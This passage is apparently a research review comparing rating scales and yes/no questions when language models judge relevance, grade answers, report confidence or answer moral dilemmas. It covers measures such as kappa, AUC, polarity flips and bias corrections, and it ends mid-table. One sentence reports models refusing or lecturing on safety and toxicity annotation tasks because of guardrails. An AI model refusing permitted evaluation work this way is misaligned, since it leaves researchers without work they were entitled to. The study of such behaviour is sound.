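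People also change their answers between formats, but in the other direction. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to say yes when they had only two options, so the models weren't simply copying a human habit. Lu and colleagues suspect a deeper inconsistency in how models interpret the two formats, and suggest that they may lack a coherent internal picture of the world. A different threshold for saying yes would produce the same figures, so the figures don't require either explanation. Lu and colleagues also warn that the results may not carry over to prompts that don't ask a model to play somebody else.

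### Higher agreement with fewer labels

In search engine research, assessors judge how well a passage answers a query. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters as assessors, with queries and human labels from two annual evaluations. The models chose either between "non-relevant" and "relevant" or among four labels: "non-relevant", "related", "highly relevant" and "perfectly relevant".

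Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For Qwen 3 8B on the 2019 data, kappa was 0.215 with four labels and 0.421 with two. Kappa was higher with two labels for all four models in both years. The share of passages that Qwen 3 8B overrated, meaning its label was higher than the human one, fell from 47% with four labels to 21% with two.

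Merging labels can raise kappa by itself, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the binary version fixed a failure of the scale. The imagined model from the previous section could tell pleased customers from displeased ones but couldn't make finer distinctions. It matched the reference half the time, against 25% by chance, so its kappa would be 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. If each half of the scale is merged into one label, kappa rises to 1 even though the model's judgments haven't changed.

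A better comparison is between the binary answers and the four-label answers reduced to two. Yu and colleagues made this comparison for overrating, using the official rule that only the top two labels count as relevant. The models overrated fewer passages this way than when they answered the binary question directly. The label "related" probably helped because it fit passages that mention the topic without answering the query. Asked for a plain yes or no, the models may have called such passages relevant. The binary format therefore made these models more lenient, whereas it made the models in Lu and colleagues' study stricter. The threshold seems to depend on what the two labels mean.

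Yu and colleagues also ran a forced choice, in which each model saw a better and a worse passage in both orders. On the 2019 data, Qwen picked the better passage both times in 51% of pairs and the worse one both times in 4%. In the other 45%, it picked a different passage when the order changed. They treat these contradictions as ties and conclude that the models miss the difference in quality but seldom prefer the worse passage. A preference for the first or second position may instead have overridden a difference the model could detect. In about three quarters of the contradictory pairs, the model put more than 95% of its probability on its choice in both orders.

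Averaging over the two orders counts each contradictory pair as half right and gives an accuracy between 72% and 77% for all four models in both years. This is well above chance but modest, and a preference for one position may lower it even after averaging. Without an AUC from the four-label answers, we can't tell whether the choices did better than the ratings.

Part of the problem is how the model judges relevance. When Yu and colleagues had another model shorten the passages without changing their meaning, the judging model gave them lower relevance labels. Misusing the labels would not make a model rate a short passage differently from a long one with the same meaning.

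The choice of statistic matters even more in comparisons across many tasks. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 sets of human annotations, and tested 11 models on it. GPT-4o had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with people on graded judgments and an average kappa of 0.28 on categorical ones, many of which were binary. These figures don't show that GPT-4o is much better at rating than at classifying, because rank correlation and kappa aren't directly comparable.

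But the formula from the previous section converts a correlation of 0.50 into one of 0.33 between yes/no answers, and kappa is also 0.33 when yes and no are equally common. GPT-4o's average kappa is only 0.05 lower, and three sets of safety judgments, on which its kappa was around −0.2, account for the whole gap. Without them, its average is 0.39. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the low scores on toxicity and safety partly to the models' guardrails, which made many models refuse or lecture. They replaced the unusable answers with random ones.

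Some texts appear in both halves of the collection. On one set of reading comprehension explanations, GPT-4o scored 0.57 on the graded judgments and 0.16 on the categorical ones, a larger gap than the formula predicts. But the graded and categorical judgments may not measure the same property, so the gap isn't evidence against the binary format.

### Finding the error and still giving the marks

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) may give the most direct view of a scale failure, because it shows both the models' judgments and their scores. Four models marked 224 exam answers by high school students, with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and explained their reasoning before giving each score. None matched the expert's score on more than 38% of the answers. A second human marker matched it on 82% of a sample of 50 and was never off by two points or more. The best model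 was off by at least two points on 26%.

In one answer, a student simplifying a trigonometric function wrote 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini 3 Pro identified the mistake and labeled it a "Major Error", but gave the answer 11 points out of 14 because most of the later steps followed correctly from the wrong function. The expert gave it 2 points. In another answer, Gemini identified that the student had checked only a few terms of a sequence and had also summed it incorrectly, but gave 10 points where the expert gave 5.

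Mao and colleagues conclude that in such cases the model fails more at following the scoring policy than at detecting errors. Deciding how many marks to deduct for a mistake is a large part of marking, and many teachers give credit for correct work that follows from an earlier slip. Gemini's score may therefore reflect a different judgment from the expert's about how serious the slip was, rather than a failure to use the scale.

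Two of the four published examples don't fit the description, because in them Gemini misjudged the work itself. In one, it took a fragment of an argument for a complete alternative method, and in the other it gave full marks for steps that the student had never written down. Gemini was off by two points or more on 64 answers. Mao and colleagues attributed 26 of these discrepancies to the severity of errors, 20 to logical rigour and 18 to missing or unusual steps.

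A control group also weakens the case for a scale failure. The same models marked 224 solutions that language models had written to the same problems, with the same marking schemes and a similar spread of expert scores. Gemini's exact matches rose from 37.7% to 67.6%, and the other three models improved by 11 to 20 points. A model that couldn't turn judgments into points should have had the same difficulty with both groups. (Students' answers may, however, contain more half-correct work, for which the conversion is harder.)

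Showing the models how to use the scale did not help much either. Mao and colleagues gave them two marked answers to the same problem, which should correct a general tendency to be generous, but the two best models stayed below 40%. An extra checking step made Gemini slightly worse.

None of these experiments had a binary version. The obvious one would ask whether each step earns its point and count the yes answers. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, tested related ideas by comparing a single scoring rubric with methods that split the grading into a list of items or separate criteria. The comparison covered essays, long answers about biology, other biology tasks and attempts to make a model produce harmful text.

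The single rubric did best, reducing mean absolute error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the score range compared with baseline graders. Going through a list of items gave no consistent advantage, though it may help small models or tasks with very long lists. Splitting the rubric into criteria was consistently worse than the simpler approaches. Leniency and compression both increase mean absolute error, so if misuse of the overall scale had been a large part of it, judging smaller pieces should have reduced the error. It may have done so, but combining the pieces may have added about as much error back.

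### Confidence in numbers, words and decisions

Researchers also ask models to rate their own answers. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered multiple-choice questions and reported their confidence in two ways, as a number from 0 to 100 and by choosing one of ten labelled classes. Kumaran also calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. The experiment happens to include a binary version too. Afterwards, each model saw its answer again and decided either to commit to it, which meant sending it to an imaginary user, or to abstain.

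He tested four models that don't reason before answering, on two sets of questions. The AUC here is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one:

| Measure of confidence | Range of AUC over models and question sets |
|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Ten labelled classes | 0.53–0.65 |
| Probabilities of the options | 0.62–0.80 |
| Commit or abstain | 0.51–0.61 |

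(The last row comes from applying the formula for a single yes/no answer to Kumaran's figures. The models abstained 3 to 22 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones.)

Labels worked about as well as numbers, so using numbers wasn't the problem. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) also compares a scale from 1 to 10 with ten verbal expressions, and uses the numbers in its main experiments because earlier work had found them better calibrated. The binary decision did no better than either kind of report. Thresholds may partly explain this, since abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83% and an extreme threshold pushes this kind of AUC towards 0.5.

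The option probabilities show that the models had better information about their answers than they reported. Misuse of the scale could explain that gap, but it wouldn't predict another pattern Kumaran found. Verbal confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. After he removed the part of verbal confidence that overlapped with the option probabilities, the remainder still predicted abstention but barely predicted correctness. Misusing the scale would add noise or distortion to a judgment of correctness, not information about a decision the model hasn't yet made. It is more likely that the reports express something other than the chance of being right, and that the model uses the scale tolerably well to express it.

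Gemma 4 31B is the exception. On one set of questions, more than 98% of its numerical reports were 100, although no model got even half of those questions right. With so many ties, no statistic can use these numbers to separate right answers from wrong ones. The option probabilities did separate them, with an AUC of at least 0.62, and the model's choices among the ten labels varied enough for Kumaran to analyse. So the model had information that its numerical reports didn't show. Of the results here, this comes closest to a plain failure of the scale, but the format that avoided it had ten labels rather than two.

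### When a new format changes the question

Changing the format sometimes changes what the model has to decide. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compared multiple choice, rating scales and free answers for three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 360 questions from a test of social stereotypes and 158 from American opinion surveys.

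In one example, a girl finds her mathematics class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing it. When asked who is bad at mathematics, Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" from three options. It strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy is bad at mathematics. When asked to answer freely, it named the boy. The last two answers contradict each other, and an error of one or two points on a scale can't explain the contradiction.

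The ranking of the models also changed with the format. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three with multiple choice and the least biased with free answers. On the opinion surveys, Mistral came closest to the human answers with multiple choice and was furthest from them with rating scales, while Gemma did the reverse.

The low average bias on the rating scales was misleading. When a story left the answer open, people would tend to choose the middle of the scale, but the models often chose answers towards the ends. Some of these answers fit the stereotype and others went against it, so they cancelled out in the average. This could mean that the models used the scale badly, avoiding the midpoint even when they had no opinion. But Merzlyakova and colleagues point out that strong disagreement may also be a sensible way to reject a statement that the story doesn't support.

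One study tested the same statements on scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, which is the closest it comes to making the questions binary without changing anything else. On the opinion questions, the two-point scale gave substantially different results from all the longer ones. This shows that having only two options affects the answers, but it doesn't show which answers reflect the models' views. Models also can't express uncertainty on a two-point scale, though that is the correct response to half of the questions about stereotypes.

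The other comparisons change the task along with the format. In multiple choice, a model can give only one answer, so it can't pick both the boy and the girl. With the rating scales, it rates a separate statement about each of them and can agree with both or neither. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that format and task can't be clearly separated.

### Which results does a scale failure explain?

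Gemma 4's confidence of 100 is the clearest case, because two other measures showed differences that the confidence scores did not show. The unused 1s and 3s in the Two Word Test are probably another case, since the models skipped exactly the ratings for which they had seen no example, which has little to do with what the phrases mean.

Other results need a different explanation. Bard separated sense from nonsense poorly even without numbers. The search models gave passages lower labels when they were shortened, and Gemini marked solutions written by other models far better than students' work on the same scale. The shift on value statements is a mismatch between the rating scale's midpoint and the threshold for yes, and on the headlines the ratings were closer to people's judgments than the binary answers were. The confidence reports in Kumaran's study seem to measure the wrong thing, whether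 they are given in numbers or words.

The remaining designs can't separate the effect of the rating scale from the model's understanding. GPT-3.5's leniency could have distorted its results on both versions of the Two Word Test, and GPT-4's two scores there aren't comparable. Gemini's generous marks could come from the conversion into points or from judging the mistakes less severely. In JUDGE-BENCH, the tasks and statistics change along with the format, and in the gender bias experiment, the question changes too. The fake watch study can't separate the two either, because Ross and colleagues used the same five answers throughout.

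## What errors does a yes-or-no question bring in?

A yes-or-no question avoids the misuse of numbers on a rating scale, but it has its own response biases. *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a 404 Media news report on a psychology study, gives an example. You are on an important call, and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Anyone who answers no to the first question should answer yes to the second, but the language models tended to answer no to both.

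In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5) on realistic moral dilemmas. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice changed with the wording of the question. People showed no such lean. Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without chatbot training, and concluded that the lean probably comes from that training.

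### Verdict, word and position

At least three biases could lead a model to answer "no". It may tend to reject whatever the question proposes, it may favour the word "no", or it may favour the last option in the prompt, which is "no" in "answer yes or no". In an ordinary yes/no question, all three lead to the same answer, so repeating the question can't separate them.

A polarity flip asks the same question in its opposite form, so that yes and no change places. In Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, one prompt asks "Do you APPROVE" of an action and its twin asks "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it, and $p_-$ the same probability when "no" endorses it. Then

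$$\text{stance} = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad \text{bias} = p_+ - p_-$$

Both run from −1 to 1. A positive stance favours the action, and a positive bias is a pull towards "yes".

Suppose a model answers yes to "approve" with probability 0.9 and no to "oppose" with probability 0.5. Its stance is 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4, and its bias is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A researcher who asked only the first question would estimate the stance as 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and one who asked only the second would estimate it as 0. Each differs by 0.4 from the estimate that uses both questions, so the size of the bias equals the error from using a single wording.

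The formulas help with a puzzle from the previous section. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, the share of headlines judged positive rose from 23.2% when "yes" meant positive to 59.3% when "no" did, a bias of −0.36. The average, 41.3%, is close to the result from the binarised ratings. The agreement may be partly luck, since the neutral labels K and L gave a much lower share.

A model that always answers no has a stance of 0 and a bias of −1. Its answers contain no information about the action, even though a stance of 0 looks neutral.

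### Huang's experiment on moral dilemmas

Huang first released the study in July 2026 and later extended it to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang tested them in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much the model reasons before it answers, and collected a total of about 1.35 million answers. The study uses twenty dilemmas on subjects such as assisted suicide, ransom and tyrannicide, nineteen of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The main results exclude two dilemmas about a vet because some models refused to answer them, which leaves eighteen.

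Each model rated how acceptable the action was, answered binary questions about it, and said in its own words what it would do. For the ratings, Huang varied everything that shouldn't matter: the range (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), the wording ("acceptable", "right" or "should"), which end of the scale was the good one, and whether the model rated the action or its alternative. After conversion to a scale from −1 to 1, and with random noise removed, the ratings of a dilemma typically varied across equivalent versions by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. (This is a standard deviation.)

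Most of that variation came from the wording and from its interaction with the direction of the scale. Reversing the scale explained about a fifth on its own, while the choice between 0–10 and 0–100 explained only 2% to 3%. Huang also tried scales with negative numbers, which had strongly affected toxicity ratings in other studies, but they changed a configuration's ratings by 0.06 or less on average, perhaps because acceptability, unlike toxicity, has a natural opposite.

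**Word and position.** For the yes/no questions, Huang crossed the polarity flip with the printed order, "yes or no" against "no or yes". This gives one bias for each order, and they split into two parts:

$$\text{word} = \tfrac{1}{2}(b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}}), \qquad \text{position} = \tfrac{1}{2}(b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}})$$

Swapping the order of "yes" and "no" in the question reverses the effect of a bias towards the last option but doesn't change the effect of a bias towards the word "no".

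Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 in the usual order. It answered no about 95% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this bias, and the printed order accounted for the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of −0.74, split more evenly between word preference and printed order. For GPT-5.5 and both Gemini models, the average bias on yes/no questions was close to zero.

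Indecision does not seem to explain why models answer no twice, although someone who is undecided may neither approve nor oppose and could honestly do so. When the models had to answer in their own words, 97.5% of the answers committed to a course of action. Huang also compares Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 mini. Both were close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, so if indecision caused the noes, both should have given them. But the pull towards the word "no" was −0.70 in one and −0.03 in the other.

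Varying both the verb ("approve" or "oppose") and the printed order of the answers still leaves the word "no" attached to the negative answer. To separate the word from the answer, Huang used letters instead, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and varied the meanings of the letters, their order and the verb. This makes eight versions of each question. A model that tends to affirm will pick whichever letter means yes, whether the verb is "approve" or "oppose".

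GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict when it answered with letters. It affirmed about 71% of the questions, although consistent answers would affirm exactly half. The result was similar when Huang replaced the letters with 1 and 2 or with plus and minus signs. Yet Luna's bias on ordinary yes/no questions was only −0.08. A balanced flip measures the total bias towards answering yes, so a preference for the affirmative verdict and a preference for the word "no" can cancel out. Averaging over the flip still keeps steady biases out of the measured stance, whatever their source. But a small total bias doesn't show that a model has no response biases, and switching to letters as a precaution may expose one that was cancelled out in the yes/no answers.

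The July version of the paper found almost no preference for either verdict in any of the leading models it covered. The preference appeared in models added later, including Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 (+0.26 without reasoning). The preference also depends on how the question is flipped. When Huang asked Luna about two opposite actions, as in the roommate example, instead of exchanging "approve" for "oppose", its preference shrank from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer clearly different from zero. Its pull towards the word "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29. Each figure therefore applies only to the model and phrasing it was measured with.

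Labeling the answers with letters can also make a model prefer one of the letters. Sonnet 4.5 had a preference of about 0.40, though that figure is based on eleven dilemmas. Earlier, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral choices.

Numeric ratings were steadier than yes-or-no answers on this material, the opposite of what researchers who add a binary control usually assume. The ratings varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent versions, while the binary bias reached 0.91. The comparison is reasonably fair, because a bias of 0.91 means that each of the two wordings misses the balanced stance by 0.91 on the same scale from −1 to 1. The advantage of numeric ratings is greatest for the models with the largest binary biases. It may be small or absent for GPT-5.5,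 whose average bias is near zero, though that average can hide larger biases that point in opposite directions on different dilemmas.

The result covers only a few dilemmas, all of them moral, and some may have appeared in the models' training data. The dilemmas also have no agreed answers, so the experiment measures consistency and can't show whether ratings or binary answers are more often right. For example, Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial action in a dilemma set in Rwanda at +0.99, while the other models averaged about −0.67. It defended the same choice in its own words, so its rating was consistent with its written answer even though it differed from the other models' ratings.

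Steady ratings can even come from a model that hardly judges. Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open model from an early phase of the study, answered near the midpoint on almost every dilemma, and its ratings varied by only 0.20. Another small model, Qwen3.6 35B, had the opposite problem, with ratings that varied by 0.40 without reasoning and 0.18 with it.

### Why the bias is largest near a tie

The binary bias wasn't spread evenly over the dilemmas. It was large where a model's rating was near zero and almost vanished where the rating was near either end. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

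$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the stance from the numeric ratings. The susceptibility $m$ is how far the form of the question pushes the model along that scale, and it is negative when the push is towards "no". The parameter $s$ describes decisiveness. The smaller $s$ is, the more abruptly the answer switches from no to yes as $\theta$ passes zero.

Take a model with $m = -0.2$ and $s = 0.2$:

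| Stance from ratings ($\theta$) | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.97 | −0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.04 |

The push is the same in every row, but at a stance of 0.8 the model is so far from undecided that the push hardly changes its answer. The contrast is sharper for a more decisive model. If $s$ is 0.05, the bias is −0.96 at a stance of 0 and almost zero at 0.5.

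A binary control built on clear cases can therefore miss the bias. If all its items were like the last row, the model would look almost unbiased, and the researcher might trust its yes/no answers on difficult items, where the bias is ten times as large. Graded judgment tasks contain many difficult items, since a fake watch that is more or less a watch belongs in the middle of the scale. The bias depends on whether an item is clear to the model, even when it is clear to people. In the Two Word Test, GPT-3.5 accepted most of the nonsense phrases even though people agreed strongly about them, presumably because many were unclear to the model.

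An average bias near zero can thus have several causes, and the number of items near a tie helps distinguish them. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas but showed almost no susceptibility to the answer word ($m = -0.03$, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.09). This is fairly good evidence that the answer word has little effect on the model, though the interval allows for a modest one. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas. Its fitted curve suggests a strong pull towards the word "no" and a weaker one towards the first option, but these were mostly hidden because the model clearly favoured one side on the other dilemmas. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive ($s = 0.03$) that the data hardly constrain its susceptibility.

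Decisiveness is separate from the temperature setting, though the two are easy to confuse. All the models ran at a temperature of 1, but $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In two open models whose probabilities Huang could read directly, reasoning roughly halved $s$ even though the sampling stayed the same.

Huang tested the curve by using the values fitted to Haiku 4.5 to predict its biases on ten new dilemmas. The predicted bias was −0.44 for the answer word and −0.37 for position, and the measured biases were −0.49 and −0.32. But the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and for position the plain average from the old dilemmas would have done better than the curve. All ten dilemmas were also near a tie for Haiku, so they didn't test whether the bias fades in clear cases. The original data are better evidence for that.

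### Letting the model answer in its own words

If the answer words and letters cause the errors, the researcher can remove them. In Huang's free-text version, the model had to name the one action it would take, without using yes, no or a letter. Two other models then read each answer and recorded which of the two actions the first model had chosen, or that it had chosen neither.

Using models to read the answers could move the problem to those models. The two readers agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite actions in the more than 22,000 cases where both found a commitment, so they disagreed only about whether an answer committed to anything. Reversing the order of the options shown to the readers, or giving those options neutral labels, changed none of the recorded choices. Huang checked 120 difficult answers without seeing the readers' classifications and disagreed about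 the chosen action in only one, though the line between committing and hedging was less certain.

For each of the 21 configurations with free-text answers, Huang correlated the choices in those answers with the numeric ratings and with the stance from the balanced binary questions across the dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87 in both cases. So the binary questions did capture the models' judgments once Huang had averaged over opposite wordings and both orders, but a single wording was unreliable.

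A single free-text answer records only the model's choice. A model that slightly prefers an action may write the same sentence as one that strongly prefers it. Token probabilities don't show this difference as they do when the answer is a single token, and repeated answers at a temperature of 1 may all be the same.

### How common is a lean towards yes or no?

In survey research, acquiescence is a respondent's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The usual estimate for people is about 10%. Braun (2025) tested five models for it in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, using nine tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. In a neutral version, the model chose between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void" for a contract clause. In other versions, Braun asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model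 disagreed.

In English, all five models chose the first label less often when the question was changed to yes-or-no. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 63% to 37%. Braun concludes that models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

The published counts fit a different conclusion better. All five models answered "no" less often in the "disagree" version than their neutral answers would imply. In that version, "no" stands for the first label, so the number of noes should be compared with how often the model chose the first label in the neutral version. Braun compares it with how often the model chose the second.

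Huang's formula measures bias without comparison to a neutral version. Llama 3.1 8B endorsed the first label in 67% of the "agree" questions and 41% of the "disagree" questions, a bias of +0.26 towards *yes*. Mistral, Gemma and the larger Llama also have biases between +0.20 and +0.30, while GPT-4o's is −0.02. Relative to the neutral version, all five models shifted away from the first label in both forms. The neutral version may have favoured the label it printed first.

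Other studies find biases towards both yes and no. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025), sixteen open models from four families answered questions, exactly half of which had yes as the correct answer. On questions such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?", asked without instructions or examples, all four families leaned towards yes. On questions about short social and physical scenes, three of the four leaned towards no. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a bias towards no on difficult reasoning tasks, and *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues) studies a bias towards yes in models that answer questions about images. Because the direction varies, a researcher can't correct for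 the bias by assuming a direction and subtracting a standard amount.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, October 2026) is the largest recent comparison. Eight models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5, judged up to 105 short moral stories in six languages and gave 1.1 million replies. Each question came in two versions, called keyings, which used opposite terms, as in "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" The paper's keying bias is half the difference between the two results, so it is half the bias defined above. It averaged −0.11, or −0.22 by the earlier formula, and was towards "no" for every combination of model and language. Its size depended more on the particular combination than on the model or language alone.

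Huang and colleagues also had models choose between letters that stood for whole statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". The models slightly favoured the second statement, by 0.05, and also favoured the statement that repeated the term in the question, by 0.08. Reversing the order of the statements removes the first preference, but removing the second also requires asking the question with the opposite term.

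Negative questions caused much more trouble. An English speaker who disagrees may answer "Do you not agree?" with either yes or no. Huang and colleagues told models to start with yes or no and finish the sentence, then compared the first word with the sentence's meaning. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to ordinary questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. In English, the exact wording made a large difference. After "Don't you think?", a yes almost always came with a sentence that affirmed the statement, but after "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?", the first word fitted this pattern only 22% of the time.

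The sentences themselves ranked the stories in nearly the same order as free answers to the same kind of question, with a median correlation of 0.94. The negative question had made the first word impossible to interpret but left the models' judgments largely unchanged.

### Which remedy works against which bias

Asking the same question again removes only random variation, and there is little of that. In Huang's numeric ratings, random noise made up about 10% of the variation across versions in the typical configuration. The other remedies each deal with some biases and leave others in place:

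| Remedy | What it deals with | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity flip, averaged | Steady pulls towards yes or no, from any source | The source stays unknown, and a model that always says no still gives no information |
| Both printed orders | Position | Word and verdict |
| Letters with swapped meanings and order, plus the flip | Separates verdict, label and position | Needs eight versions of each question |
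| Correction from balanced questions | The average lean of one model on one kind of question | Needs known answers and the model's probabilities |
| Free text | Answer words, labels and printed order | Needs a reader, and loses degrees |
| More reasoning | Often reduces large biases | Works unevenly |

**Correction.** A researcher who has the probabilities can correct the lean afterwards. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, take about 100 questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers and calculate the average difference between the log probabilities of the two words:

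$$c = \text{average of } \big(\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})\big)$$

For each new question, the corrected answer is yes if its difference is greater than $c$. This moves the threshold without changing the order of the items, so it can't improve an AUC calculated from the same differences, but it can improve accuracy a lot. On simple reading comprehension questions, the raw version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer about 91% of the time and was right on 59%. After the correction, it was right on 88%. The instruction-trained version went from 87% to 89%, so the original 28-point gap between the two models came almost entirely from a misplaced threshold.

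The correction has to come from similar material. When Bhatt and Ivanova reused a correction on another model or another style of prompt, it kept most of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. When they reused it on another data set, it did so in 22%. In their earlier study, they tried a simpler method that needs no labelled questions, subtracting the preference for yes or no that a model shows when there is no question. This removed just over half of the average bias on one set, but on the other it reversed the bias, leaving it about the same size.

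**Reasoning.** For Sonnet 4.5, reasoning moved the yes/no bias 0.70 closer to zero. For Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the pull towards the last option but not the pull towards the word "no". Luna's yes/no bias stayed at about −0.08 at every reasoning level, while its hidden preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22. It is also worth checking that the model reasoned at all, because Sonnet 4.6 on its lowest setting produced no reasoning in 96.5% of calls.

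A polarity flip, which asks the opposite question, works only if the two questions really are opposites, and many graded properties have no convenient opposite term. For example, "kind" is not the opposite of "toxic", because a comment can be neither. The obvious flip of "Is a fake watch a watch?" is "Is a fake watch not a watch?", but a yes or no to a negative question like this is hard to interpret. A safer version shows "A fake watch is a watch" and "A fake watch is not a watch" as two lettered statements, asks which is true, and swaps both the order and the letters. This avoids an ambiguous yes or no, but the model still has to handle the "not" in the second statement.

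## Does success on the binary version show a grasp of degrees?

A model can answer every yes/no question correctly without distinguishing how much of the property each item has. Take four comments that people rate 1, 3, 5 and 7 for toxicity: a thank-you note, a sarcastic remark, an insult and a death threat. Suppose one model internally scores them 1, 3, 5 and 7, and another scores them 1, 1, 7 and 7. With a threshold of 4, both models label the first two comments non-toxic and the last two toxic. If people label them the same way, both models get 100% accuracy.

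Each correct answer shows only that the model put the comment on the right side of the threshold. A thousand more comments wouldn't distinguish the two models, because every question uses the same threshold. Borderline comments would make the test harder and locate the threshold more precisely, but the insult and the death threat would still both be above it.

A forced choice between the insult and the threat would distinguish the models, since the second model would have to guess. The test works only if both items are on the same side of the threshold.

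### "Even Mike can bake a cake"

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, August 2026) compared how people and Llama 3.3 70B understand "even" and "only", and found ratings that look a lot like those of the second model. "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests Mike isn't much of a baker, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests he is better than everyone else.

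They wrote 60 sentences, half with each word, about people doing things that take some ability. A group of 108 people rated the ability of the person described from 1 to 5. Each participant saw one of four layouts, with the scale horizontal or vertical and high ability at one end or the other. Llama rated every sentence 20 times in each layout.

| | Mean rating, "even" | Mean rating, "only" |
|---|---|---|
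| People | 2.07 | 4.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.41 | 5.00 |

Llama's ratings went in the same direction as people's but were more extreme. It gave the highest possible rating to all 30 "only" sentences, every time and in every layout. Brousse and Radpour didn't include a yes/no question, but if they had asked "Is this person good at it?", Llama would presumably have said no for "even" and yes for "only", as most people would. The yes/no answers would then have matched almost perfectly, without showing that Llama's ratings were more extreme.

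The pattern remained when the layout or direction of the scale changed, which counts against several kinds of scale failure. If Llama tended to pick whichever label came last, its ratings should have reversed when the labels were reversed. If it simply tended to give high ratings, its "even" ratings should have been higher than people's, but they were lower. Brousse and Radpour conclude that the ratings depend on what the words mean rather than on how the scale is arranged.

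However, reversing the scale would not remove a habit of choosing its ends, because the ends only swap places. Llama 3.3 70B seems to have this habit, since it also gave most campaign advertisements a 1 or an 8 in Licht and colleagues' study. Such habits vary between models. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models used much of a 1-to-10 scale when they rated solutions to mathematics problems, while two Qwen3 models rated the same solutions mostly near 10. Brousse and Radpour tested only one model, so the 5s it gave could reflect either its judgment or its way of using scales.

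The 5s may also be reasonable, since Mike arguably deserves the top rating if nobody else can bake a cake. Because the scale stops at 5, the ratings can't show whether Llama would rank some of the 30 people as more able than others. Forcing it to choose between pairs of "only" sentences could show this.

### What a third grade reveals

Language models also grade answers during the training of other models, often with a simple pass or fail. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, asks which changes in a judge's underlying scores such verdicts can't reveal. He assumes that each verdict comes from an unreported score $S$, and that an answer passes if its score is above a cutoff $\tau$. A stretch multiplies every score's distance from the cutoff by the same positive number $d$:

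$$S' = \tau + d\,(S - \tau)$$

Scores move away from the cutoff if $d$ is above 1 and towards it if $d$ is below 1, but none crosses it, so no verdict changes.

For example, suppose that the cutoff is 5 and the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. Doubling the distances from the cutoff gives a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, and 84% of answers pass in both cases. Now add a second cutoff at 4, so that the judge can also call a criterion "partially met":

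| | Not met | Partially met | Fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 6, standard deviation 1 | 2.3% | 13.6% | 84.1% |
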